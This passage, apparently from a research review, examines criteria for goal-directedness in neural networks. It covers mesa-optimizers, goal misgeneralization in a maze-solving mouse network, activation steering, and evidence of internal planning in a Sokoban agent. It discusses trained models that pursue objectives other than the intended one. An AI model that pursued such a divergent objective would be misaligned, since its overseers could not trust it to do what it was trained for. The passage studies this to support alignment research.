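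Including retraining creates a problem for inner alignment, however, because training adapts a policy to score well on the base objective. If an experimenter reverses the controls and then retrains the network, the adaptation is evidence of what the training process pursues, but it cannot show whether the trained network pursues something else. The agent that ran past the coin, for instance, came from a training process that would have adapted it to reversed controls so that it collected more coins.

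A network's behavior can still change after its parameters are frozen, though. A network with a memory can track the effects of its last few moves, and a user can tell a language model that the controls have changed. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree and timescale. A person can respond to cold weather within minutes by putting on a coat, whereas a species may need many generations to evolve thicker fur. They place language models near the top of this range because people can teach them some things in a prompt.

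How to judge a frozen network therefore depends on whether it receives any information about the change. Kenton and colleagues assume that the agent is aware of an intervention on a mechanism. A frozen network that gets no sign of the reversal will give the same commands as before, whatever its goal, so its failure to adapt isn't evidence that it lacks the goal. Similarly, a driver who doesn't know that a car's steering is reversed may turn the wrong way while still wanting to get home.

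### Devaluing an outcome

Psychologists have long used a related test to separate goal-directed actions from habits. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment in which animals learned a simple task, such as pressing a lever for a reward. The experimenter then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the animals had an aversion to it. When the animals returned to the task, pressing no longer produced any reward. Animals with only moderate training pressed less, apparently because they had been pressing to get the reward and no longer wanted it.

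Experimenters withhold the reward during the final test so that the animals learn nothing new about pressing. If pressing still delivered the unpleasant food, even a purely habitual animal might gradually stop, since each press would have a bad result. The animals have a chance to learn that the food has changed in value, but they must connect this to pressing on their own, and those that press out of habit keep pressing. According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, experimenters can add the same test to maze tasks to find out whether a rat runs to a place for the food or makes its turns automatically.

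Experimenters can also devalue a reward without sickness, by letting the animal drink its fill beforehand. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice drank freely for 45 minutes before the test. On one day they drank the flavor they had earned in training, and on another day a different flavor. Mice with limited training pressed the lever less after drinking the earned flavor than after drinking the other one, so a general loss of appetite could not explain the difference.

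Devaluation changes how much the outcome is worth, while the reversed controls change how actions lead to outcomes. Psychologists test responses to the second kind of change with contingency degradation, in which the reward starts arriving whether or not the animal acts. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* defines goal-directed behavior by both tests, so a goal-directed animal presses less when it no longer wants the food and also when pressing no longer affects whether the food arrives. The two tests can give different results. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* cites studies in which rats with damage to hippocampal structures still responded to devaluation but not to contingency degradation.

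The tests have also proved less reliable in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments, carried out between 2011 and 2016, in which extended practice failed to produce habits in healthy volunteers. When a person passes the devaluation test after long training, it isn't clear whether no habit formed or the person overrode it.

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) outline a version for AI agents. An agent learns to earn rewards by responding to cues. The experimenter then makes one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent so, and tests the agent without feedback. They warn that an agent can solve such simple tasks in many ways, so behavior alone reveals little about the mechanism. If they could find the pathway inside the network that links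 a cue directly to a response, they would also silence it and check whether the agent became sensitive to the outcome's value again.

This test is stricter than a counterfactual criterion that allows retraining. A frozen maze network with no input for the cheese's value cannot pass it, because the network has no way to detect that the cheese has gone bad. Retraining that rewarded avoiding the bad cheese would produce a network that avoided it, but the retraining could have simply replaced one habit with another.

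### Searching for a represented objective

The search criterion comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on the results it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the search that produced its shape. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer, and its mesa-objective is the objective its search uses.

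Some networks meet the definition by design. TreeQN, a reinforcement learning agent that Hubinger and colleagues cite, was built to search a tree of predicted future states while estimating the value of its actions. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with networks that might learn such a search during training without anyone intending it. A system that learns a separate correct output for every input, like the lookup table, cannot be a mesa-optimizer under their definition.

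Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, which is what the system appears to optimize or, more formally, what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behavior. Arguably every system has a behavioral objective. A bottle cap's might assign 1 to whatever the cap in fact does and 0 to everything else, the same construction that made every deterministic policy optimal under the utility-fit criterion. They regard such an objective as neither interesting nor useful. They expect a real optimizer to have a more meaningful behavioral objective, because it systematically selects its actions to serve its mesa-objective.

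The two objectives can still differ. Suppose a planner searches for routes to the cheese, but an error always shifts the cheese one square to the left on its map. In every maze, it goes to the square left of the cheese and stops there. An observer would infer from this behavior that its objective is to reach that square. But its search scores routes by whether they reach the cheese, and if an engineer corrected the map, the planner would go to the cheese.

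Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer in unfamiliar situations to keep optimizing its mesa-objective more reliably than the base objective, because it computes its actions from the mesa-objective. In a footnote, they say their underlying worry is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is sufficient to produce coherent objectives, but consider it unclear whether this is true or whether search is necessary.

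### Mark Xu's convergence conjecture

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, by Mark Xu, offers a similar definition. Roughly, an agent is mechanistically goal-directed if one can separate it into a goal and an optimization process that pursues the goal. The goal should be a fairly compact part of the mechanism, and the process should be able to achieve it in a broad range of environments. Xu's definition resembles the prediction criterion, except that the goal hypothesis must improve predictions of the agent's internal structure rather than its behavior.

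Xu explains the distinction between behavioral and mechanistic properties with an analogy from computer science. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string of symbols, moves between a fixed set of states, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. In a nondeterministic automaton, they may allow several next states, and the machine accepts the string if any possible path ends in an accepting state. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts exactly the same strings, so whether a machine is nondeterministic does not depend on which strings it accepts.

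But the deterministic version is often far larger. Suppose an automaton must accept a string of a's and b's whenever the tenth symbol from the end is an a. A nondeterministic automaton can do this with 11 states, but a deterministic one needs 1,024 because it has to keep track of the last ten symbols. Xu calls a machine behaviorally nondeterministic if it is simpler to describe as nondeterministic, and mechanistically nondeterministic if its mechanism works that way. The 1,024-state machine is therefore behaviorally nondeterministic but mechanistically deterministic. Similarly, a complete maze table would be behaviorally goal-directed but not mechanistically so.

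Xu conjectures that a behaviorally goal-directed agent would also be mechanistically goal-directed under certain conditions, perhaps including sufficiently complicated goals and sufficiently diverse environments. Xu also proposes narrower conjectures, for example that an agent that tends to achieve its goal would contain explicit optimization, and that an agent that appears to have a simple goal would represent that goal explicitly. One of Xu's open questions is whether a "grab-bag" of heuristics could reliably achieve complicated goals in diverse environments. If it could, it would be a counterexample.

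The conjecture is somewhat plausible because a complete maze table soon becomes too large to build. *General agents contain world models* (2025) supports part of it with a proof about environments that the agent can observe fully. If an agent's performance stays within a set distance of the best possible on a wide enough variety of simple tasks with goals, it must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. A planner needs such a model, among other things, but the theorem does not establish that the agent uses its model to search.

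Adam Shimi, whose literature review Xu drew on, disputes the way Xu contrasts the two notions. He thinks a maze solver that runs a depth-first search and one that follows good heuristics would behave alike only in the situations someone had tried. If they behaved alike in every possible situation, he would consider their internal differences irrelevant. Shimi therefore sees finding a search procedure as useful for predicting untested behavior, whereas Hubinger and colleagues use it to decide whether the system is an optimizer.

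### What counts as search

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general and precise definition of an optimizer, which makes it hard to determine whether a particular network is one. For example, it isn't clear how many candidates a system must consider. Many maze networks finish by computing a number for each of four moves and taking the move with the highest. If comparing four numbers is search, a large share of trained policies meet this part of the definition automatically. Requiring five candidates, or fifty, would be arbitrary. It seems more relevant whether the numbers are estimates of how well each move serves an objective or the strengths of four learned reflexes.

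It is also unclear whether the system must evaluate its candidates one by one. One planner might list whole routes and measure them. Another might mark the cheese's square 0, every open square next to it 1, every unmarked neighbor of those squares 2, and so on until the numbers reach the mouse. The mouse then always steps to a lower number. The second planner finds a shortest route without representing any whole route before the mouse moves. It surely belongs in the same category as the first, but a researcher who looked for rejected routes inside it would find none.

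The hardest case is a network trained on the results of past searches. Suppose an engineer runs a planner on a million mazes and trains a network to copy its first move in each. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of a proposed taxonomy, distinguishes these two kinds of program. A direct optimizer works out a good answer at run time by finding what scores highest on an objective. An amortized optimizer evaluates a fixed function that it learned earlier. The summary treats them as the ends of a spectrum and suggests that sophisticated systems, including people, combine both.

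The definition from Hubinger and colleagues excludes the copying network if it has only learned good rules of thumb, because the search took place before the network began to act. Yet those rules might reproduce much of what the planner would do. Xu asks how much such "cached optimization" heuristics can encode, and nobody has a general answer. Many real programs combine search with learned heuristics. A chess program, for example, may search several moves ahead and then judge the resulting positions with a learned function that summarizes a great deal of earlier play. As the search gets shorter and the learned function gets better, the program gradually changes from a direct optimizer into an amortized one, and the definition doesn't specify where the change occurs.

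### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, a response to the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, argues that the word "optimizer" covers two different things. A selection process can try many options and get feedback on how good each one is before it outputs its choice, and only that final output matters. Simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly proposes and tests solutions, is a typical example. A control process, such as the targeting system of a heat-seeking missile, takes one path through the world. It cannot go back and try another, and every action affects which options remain.

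Hubinger and colleagues' definition includes selection and excludes control. Demski agrees that nobody needs to worry about bottle caps, but he points out that the definition also excludes much more capable systems. Plants achieve complicated goals in complicated environments without any apparent representation of a target. A guided missile might keep a simple model of its target's location and calculate its course from explicit formulas, though Demski was not sure how real missiles work. Such a missile would have no goal under the search criterion if it never compared alternatives, even though it would still follow a target that changed direction.

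The two processes are often nested. A chess program has to play each game once, and every move counts, so it is a control process. But it chooses its moves by running a selection process over possible continuations. Demski says the best known way to build very powerful controllers is to put a search inside them, but he thinks a controller starts to seem agent-like before that stage. A controller without search might also be severely misaligned, though in his view not through explicitly planned treachery.

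The distinction also affects how one measures success. A selection process has explicit options and an explicit objective, so an observer can compare the option it picked with a random one. For a control process, the observer has to decide what else the system could have done, and often has to infer its objective. A planner with a wrong map may select the best route on the map and still perform badly in the maze. Demski suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system, but says he is still somewhat confused about the issue.

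### Three mice in a maze with reversed controls

A thought experiment with three mice shows how the four criteria differ. The first mouse runs the planner from the opening maze example, which assumes that "left" moves the mouse left. The second runs the lookup table from the same example, which has entries only for situations from training. The third, the smell follower, has no map. It compares the smell on the neighboring squares and moves toward the strongest.

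In the training mazes, exactly one route leads from the mouse to the cheese, and the smell spreads only through open squares, weakening with every step away from the cheese. The three mice therefore give identical commands. An experimenter then puts each mouse in a five-square corridor that appeared in training, with the mouse on square 3 and the cheese on square 5, at the right-hand end. This time, "left" moves the mouse right and "right" moves it left.

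If the mice get no sign of the reversal, all three give the command "right" and move to square 2, give it again and move to square 1, and then push against the wall indefinitely. The planner recalculates after every step, but it still assumes that "right" moves it right, so it reaches the same answer each time. All three use only what they currently sense, and the corridor looks and smells as it did in training.

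The three mice get the same result under the utility-fit criterion because their recorded behavior is the same. They act optimally for reaching the cheese in training and for reaching the far end in the reversed corridor. A utility function over positions relative to the cheese cannot fit both behaviors, but one that rewards particular commands can. A desire for cheese combined with a belief that the controls are normal can also fit both, if the researcher allows mistaken beliefs.

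The prediction criterion cannot distinguish the mice either. Suppose half of the recorded choices come from normal mazes and half from reversed ones, and each choice alone decides whether the mouse gets the cheese. A cheese hypothesis that accounts for the reversal is then right half the time, so the best-fitting β and the maximum entropy score are both 0. If the hypothesis instead includes the mistaken belief about the controls, it predicts every command, but so does the rule "give the command that points toward the stronger smell".

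The counterfactual criterion only gets a fair test when the mice can find out about the reversal, and then the result depends on details of their design:

| What the mouse can register | Planner | Table | Smell follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the reversal | Gets stuck at the wall | Gets stuck at the wall | Gets stuck at the wall |
| A lamp that lights up when the controls are reversed | Reaches the cheese if its model of the controls uses the lamp | Reaches the cheese if it has correct entries for a lit lamp | Gets stuck, because it responds only to smell |
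| Its last command and what happened next | Reaches the cheese if it revises its model of the controls | Reaches the cheese if it has correct entries for this extra information | Reaches the cheese if it swaps its commands when the smell gets weaker |

A smell follower with the swapping rule needs four moves instead of two. Its first command takes it to square 2, where the smell is weaker, so it swaps its commands and walks to square 5. It has adapted to a change in what its actions do, which satisfies the counterfactual criterion for this reversal, although it has no map and never compares routes. A planner that could register its last move but never revised its model would satisfy the search criterion but fail the counterfactual one, because it would stay at the wall. If retraining counted as adaptation, every version of all three mice would pass the counterfactual criterion, as long as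 whoever built or trained them knew about the reversal and redid the work.

The planner that never revises its model may still seem to want the cheese, and an engineer could support this view by editing the model so that "left" means a step to the right. The planner would immediately give the command "left" and go to the cheese, with its objective and search procedure unchanged. The original table has no single place that stores what the commands do, so the engineer would have to correct its entries one by one. The smell follower is harder to classify because its reflex includes a link from each direction to a command, and swapping two of those links would also send it to the cheese. If the links count as its beliefs about the controls, the engineer has corrected those beliefs. If they count as its policy, the engineer has built a different smell follower. The counterfactual criterion gives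 no rule for deciding between these descriptions.

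## A maze solver that pursues two goals and has no known search procedure

Langosco and colleagues trained networks to steer a simulated mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. They published this experiment together with the coin game, and the two were among the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Other researchers have since examined the internal workings of one of the maze networks, so its behavior and mechanism can be at least partly compared.

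### Training with the cheese in one corner

Each network receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the maze and outputs a probability for each of the mouse's five actions: up, down, left, right and doing nothing. It has no memory, so it computes each move from the current picture alone. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of a randomly generated maze, at most 25 squares wide. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route joins any two open squares. Reaching the cheese earns 10 points and ends the episode.

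In the best-known version, Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top-right corner during training. When they later put it in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained networks with the cheese at a random spot inside a larger top-right region. Networks trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they still used location as a cue unless the region was quite large. The network that researchers have studied most closely comes from this series and was trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right five-by-five squares.

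In that network's training mazes, reaching the cheese and going to the top right require almost the same moves, because the two routes usually coincide until the mouse is close to both targets. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the task so that a dish can share the cheese's square. When it does, every shortest path to the dish is also a shortest path to the cheese, so the reward cannot favor either goal over the other. The goals overlap less when the cheese can be anywhere in a five-by-five region. A mouse that went to the far corner and stopped would often miss the cheese, so training also rewarded finding the cheese after arriving in the region.

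### Five thousand choices between the cheese and the corner

In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran this 3.5-million-parameter network in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 mazes that had both cheese outside the training region and a decision square, where the mouse's route to the cheese splits from its route to the top-right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

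They then tried to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those two squares. A formula using all three was right 82.4% of the time in mazes held out from the fitting, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". As any of the distances grew, the mouse became less likely to reach the cheese. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%, while dropping either of the others left it near 82%.

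The 2023 blog post of the same title describes two mazes that show how strongly the cheese's distance from the corner affects the mouse's behavior. In one, the mouse makes a four-square detour to collect the cheese. In the other, the cheese is farther from the corner, and the mouse won't make even a two-square detour for it.

The influence of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is unexpected, because only the number of steps should matter to a mouse that maximized reward. Mini and colleagues take this influence as a sign that cheese attracts the mouse more when it is visually close, even across a wall. The evidence for this is modest. Dropping the factor lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and when they repeated the analysis on 13 networks with different training regions, the factor had zero weight in three.

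They conclude more broadly that the network pursues several goals, and that features of the maze determine which one prevails. Even "two goals" is a simplification, because in some mazes the mouse reaches neither the cheese nor the corner, and often settles somewhere below the corner. According to the blog post, the researchers at first dismissed these cases as exceptions, but later decided that the network's goals were more complex than reaching the cheese and the corner.

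### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer in this kind of network consists of channels, each a grid of activations that roughly lines up with the picture. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues noticed that channel 55 has positive activations where the cheese is, and that these move when the cheese moves. They looked through the other channels by eye and found ten more like it.

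They tested these 11 channels with activation patching. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, swapping in activations from another maze with cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behavior, however different the walls are. Swapping in activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere should change it. Across 200 mazes, patching changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

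The 11% means that the channels also carry other information, or that the patch itself disturbs the network. In the 60% of cases where moving the represented cheese made no difference, the mouse may have been heading for the corner anyway, or other parts of the network may still have held the true position. In a second, less clear-cut measurement, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, patching the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the second maze was chosen at random and by 0.88% when its cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues call this result somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels tracked only cheese, though the average includes many squares where the cheese hardly matters.

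### How far the mouse can be redirected

Mini and colleagues could often redirect the mouse by editing a single activation in channel 55. To measure how well this works, they removed the cheese, chose a target square, and computed the probability of each correct move along the direct route to it. They took the geometric mean of these probabilities so that routes would not score lower just for being long. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when they edited one activation and 0.695 when they edited one in each of the 11 channels. If every correct move had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a mistake only about 1% of the time, although it could still reach the target eventually after wrong turns.

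Success also fell as the target got farther from the route to the top-right corner. In the comments on the blog post, one of the researchers guessed that editing about 11 activations would redirect the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of registering where the cheese is.

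Mini and colleagues also recorded all the activations in this layer with and without cheese in a maze. When they subtracted the difference, the "cheese vector", from the layer's activations as the mouse moved, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. Adding the vector instead did not change how strongly the mouse sought the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the mouse there, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once, which suggests that the two influences are at least partly separate.

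A later study, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, suggests caution in generalizing from these edits. It examines a smaller network trained to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and then a gem. The same channels respond to all the targets, at different strengths. In a maze where the agent could go straight to any target, it collected the blue key first 93% of the time. After the experimenter added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went for the green key 94% of the time. The study warns that such an edit may work through a different pathway from the one the network normally uses to select a target.

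### From the cheese's position to a move

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines a layer of the cheese network just before the final layers that combine everything into a move. Channel 73 in this layer pushes the mouse to the right. The study collected mazes in which the channel was strongly active at the decision square. When the cheese was in its training region, it lay to the right in 98% of these mazes, and the mouse went right in 98%. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went right in 98%, but the cheese lay to the right in only 33%. In the rest, going right led to the corner.

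Channel 121 does the same for moving up. To test whether it affects behavior, the experimenter set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up seldom helps. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. The study's hypothesis is that many components each push the mouse toward a particular move, and the final layers add up these effects.

*Exploring shard-like behavior* tested the same network in mazes with no inner walls. Without cheese, the network steered toward the top right only near the edges and corners, and its moves in the middle followed no clear pattern. Adding cheese changed its moves nearby but hardly affected them far away. Yet probes detected the cheese in every layer, with perfect accuracy in most of them, so the network had this information even where it made little use of it. Training included nothing like a maze without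 inner walls, though, so the lack of a clear pattern in the middle may reflect a failure of competence rather than the network's goals.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* offers what it calls a wild guess about why training left both a corner goal and a cheese goal: the network first learned to go to the corner, then began to learn about cheese, and kept the old habit because training stopped once it always succeeded. Evidence from similar agents makes this more plausible. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on a grid where the cheese was in the top-left corner about a third of the time and could be anywhere else the rest of the time. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed for the top-left region and passed through the cheese if it could, and only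 later went straight to the cheese. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, agents that trained on one target object and then on another still valued features of the first.

### One utility function or two goals

None of these studies tested the cheese network against the four criteria, so the verdicts below come from applying the definitions to the studies' findings.

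Whether the mouse meets the utility-fit criterion depends on which utility functions are allowed. If the cheese and the corner must each have a fixed value, discounted by the number of steps, then cheese two steps away should attract the mouse more than cheese four steps away, unless the corner is also much closer. The two detours from the blog post seem to show the opposite. A utility function can fit them if the value of cheese can fall as the cheese gets farther from the corner.

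The formula that Mini and colleagues fitted is close to being such a function. It has the form

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where z is a constant minus a weighted sum of the three distances. If z is the utility of the cheese minus the utility of the corner, this is the maximum-entropy formula for a choice between two options, with β set to 1. The criterion therefore gives the network a goal, but it cannot say whether there are two goals that take turns or one goal whose values depend on the maze. Both descriptions imply the same choices.

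*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* fit utilities directly to networks trained to reach colored shapes in mazes. It gave each object a single score per network and used the scores to predict which of two objects the network would reach first more often. The predictions were right for 89.73% of held-out pairs, although training did not require the networks to rank unfamiliar objects consistently. But the choice frequency for each pair came from 100 different mazes, so the scores would average out any effect of the objects' locations, which mattered most for the cheese network.

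It is also hard to know in advance which features a utility function should include. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so color mattered more than shape. In the newer networks, the reverse was usually true.

### Predicting where the mouse will go

Assuming that the mouse wants the cheese predicts its behavior very well in the training mazes, where it reliably reaches the cheese. Elsewhere, the prediction fails in 28.6% of the mazes with a real choice, and in 60% of the smaller mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner. The failure rate depends on where the tester puts the cheese, just as maximum entropy scores depend on which situations are included. Assuming that the mouse wants the corner gives worse predictions overall in the 5,239 mazes, and the formula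 with three distances predicts better than either assumption.

The prediction criterion requires comparing a description based on goals with one that has no goals, so improving on a single-goal description isn't enough. The summed pushes could provide a description without goals, but nobody has worked them out in enough detail to make the comparison. Langosco and colleagues made this kind of comparison in a much simpler grid, using the method of Orseau and colleagues. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a mouse that kept going to the goal's old position was an agent, and 0.07 for one that wandered when its starting point changed. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization requires the agent hypothesis to fit the new behavior better than the alternative, but they concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. For the cheese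 network, the prediction criterion favors a context-dependent goal over a fixed one, but it isn't known whether any goal hypothesis predicts the network's behavior better than a good description of reflexes.

### Moving the cheese

Moving the cheese changes which moves lead to it, and the picture given to the network shows the new position. The mouse usually changes course to reach the cheese when the cheese is nearby or close to the corner. When the cheese is farther away, the mouse often carries on toward the corner. By the counterfactual criterion, the network has the goal of reaching the cheese only in some situations.

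Treating the top-right corner as the mouse's goal explains its behavior no better. The mouse adjusts its moves to reach that corner through mazes with different walls and sizes, as a system with that goal should. But it doesn't steer there from the middle of an empty maze, even though nothing blocks its way.

We would learn little about this network by reversing its controls, because it has no memory of its last command and a single picture doesn't show what "left" now does.

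### A represented target and the missing search

Mini and colleagues call the cheese-tracking channels a goal representation, which could be read as the represented objective that the search criterion requires. A commenter on their blog post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation rather than just a belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a place that tracks the cheese's location, and that changing the represented position is one way to change that motivation.

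This answer is reasonable for someone who wants to steer the network, but it doesn't satisfy the search criterion. The planner from the opening example also has the cheese's position on its map, and editing that position would redirect it. But its objective is the rule that scores routes by whether they reach the cheese. Nobody has found such a rule in the network, or any process that generates moves or routes for it to score. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization.

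The network could still search in its earlier layers, even though summing the pushes involves no comparison of plans. The channels that push the mouse up or right come late in the network, and in training mazes they already encode the correct direction. At a fork in a maze without loops, "up" is correct only if that branch eventually leads to the cheese, perhaps dozens of squares later. The earlier layers must therefore trace the route or approximate it with good rules of thumb, and these studies do not explain how.

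Before releasing the results, TurnTrout asked readers of *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to guess how the network worked and whether it had a single mesa-objective that it planned over. One reader gave that possibility a probability of 0.5% and expected something stranger, involving a signal that spreads outward from the cheese and the mouse. Another suggested that the network might merge small patches of the maze into larger ones, keeping track of which openings connect. Either mechanism could find a route without listing candidates. Mini and colleagues found their channels by looking for activations that follow the cheese, which is a good way to find a target but could easily miss a search procedure.

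A different maze network shows what such a search might look like. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that repeats the same computation many times to mark the path between two points. Pictures of its output after each repetition suggest that it finds dead ends, marks them as not on the path, and spreads those marks back through the maze until only the route remains. The post calls this "technically a learned optimizer", because it can connect any two points, though it can do little else. Researchers could watch the process because the network produces an output at every repetition, unlike the cheese network, which shows nothing until its final move. Finding search-like parts in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban required much more detailed reverse-engineering, described in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025).

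The failure to find search in the cheese network is therefore weak evidence that it has none. The network's design is a somewhat better reason to doubt that it searches. It has only 15 convolutional layers, most of which pass information between neighboring positions, and it starts its computation again at every move. By comparison, the post on dead-end filling shows 40 repetitions for a 33-by-33 maze. But the cheese network's grids get coarser from layer to layer, so each later step covers more of the maze, and the 15 layers could still be enough for a short search.

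## A Sokoban player that plans internally with values unlike its reward

Nobody has found a search procedure in the cheese network, but researchers have come much closer with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so many mistakes are permanent. For example, a box pushed into a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level can no longer be solved.

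Most of the experiments use computer-generated levels with four boxes and four targets on a ten-by-ten grid, whose outermost squares are always walls. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, and earns 10 for finishing the level. It also loses 0.1 points at every step, so the base objective favors quick solutions. Training also discounts later rewards, with γ = 0.97.

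### A network without a built-in planner

*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced this type of network, the deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). "Model-free" means that nobody gives the network a model of the game or programs it to search. Its designers chose a flexible architecture and relied on training with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to produce planning.

The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one activation for every square of the grid. At each update, a square's new activations depend mainly on the current activations at that square and its eight neighbors, combined through sets of weights called kernels, which are the same everywhere on the grid. The activations carry over from one move to the next, so this network, unlike the cheese network,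 can continue a computation it began several moves earlier.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained and released a copy with 1.29 million parameters. After two billion training steps, it solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty ones. The makers of the level collection had selected the medium-difficulty levels because a less capable DRC network failed on them.

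### Extra time before the first move

The early evidence for planning was behavioral. Experimenters can show the network the opening position several times and discard the moves it chooses, which lets its activations keep updating before it acts. Six of these "thinking steps" raised the solve rate on medium levels by 4.7%, and the gain was larger for levels with longer optimal solutions. Without the thinking steps, the network failed some levels that it could solve with them. In those levels, it tended to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which earned a quick point but blocked another box's path.

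The agent also delays on its own. Near the start of some levels it walks in a circle without touching a box, losing 0.1 points per step. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles and tested in several ways whether they give the network time to compute. Six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the cycles that would have occurred in the first five moves. When the experimenters replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original course for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than walking. These networks stood still for many of the steps they would otherwise have spent pacing, and the total time spent in cycles stayed about the same.

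Pacing for six steps loses the agent 0.6 points, while finishing a level gains it 10. Ignoring discounting, pacing therefore increases expected reward if it raises the chance of finishing by more than about six percentage points.

Extra time would also help a network that only extracted more complex features from the image, so these results don't establish that it plans. The number of thinking steps a level needs is only weakly related to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, must examine to solve it. But carrying over computation from earlier moves clearly matters. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, trained similar Sokoban agents with and without memory between moves, keeping computation per move about equal. At the smallest budget, the best agent with memory had four layers and outscored the best agent without it, which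 had eight.

### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained two probes on their own DRC(3,3). For a given square, one probe predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if any, and the other predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it.

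Each probe used only the activations at one square and had 160 parameters, so it could hardly have worked out a route itself. Both probes did far better than probes trained on the raw observation. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions for every square as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over the first few moves, these routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often with several growing at once. In some levels, an obvious but impossible route appeared first, and a longer one that worked then replaced it. Bush and colleagues interpret this as the network evaluating its plans, but they support this only with examples.

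Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that a similar probe could predict box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The probe's results also supported their explanation of pacing. The decoded plan had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed moves and false alarms) of 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at matching times outside cycles. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them.

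However, decoding a plan from a network doesn't show how the network computed it. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues also trained a network without memory, and a probe predicted its box moves about as well, with an F1 score of 84.5%. That network computed its plan from scratch at every move, and the plan didn't improve as the level went on. The DRC's plan does improve with time, as do the plans of the agents Anokhin and colleagues built. Their four-layer agent began with a more complete plan than their two-layer agent, which caught up within a few moves and scored almost the same.

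To test whether the plan affects behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They then edited its activations to mark the short route as "never" and to point the agent toward the long one. Depending on the layer edited, the agent took the longer walk in 90% to 99% of trials and pushed a box the longer way in 56% to 81%. Random edits of similar size produced the longer walk in 28% to 34% of trials and the longer push in 4% to 32%.

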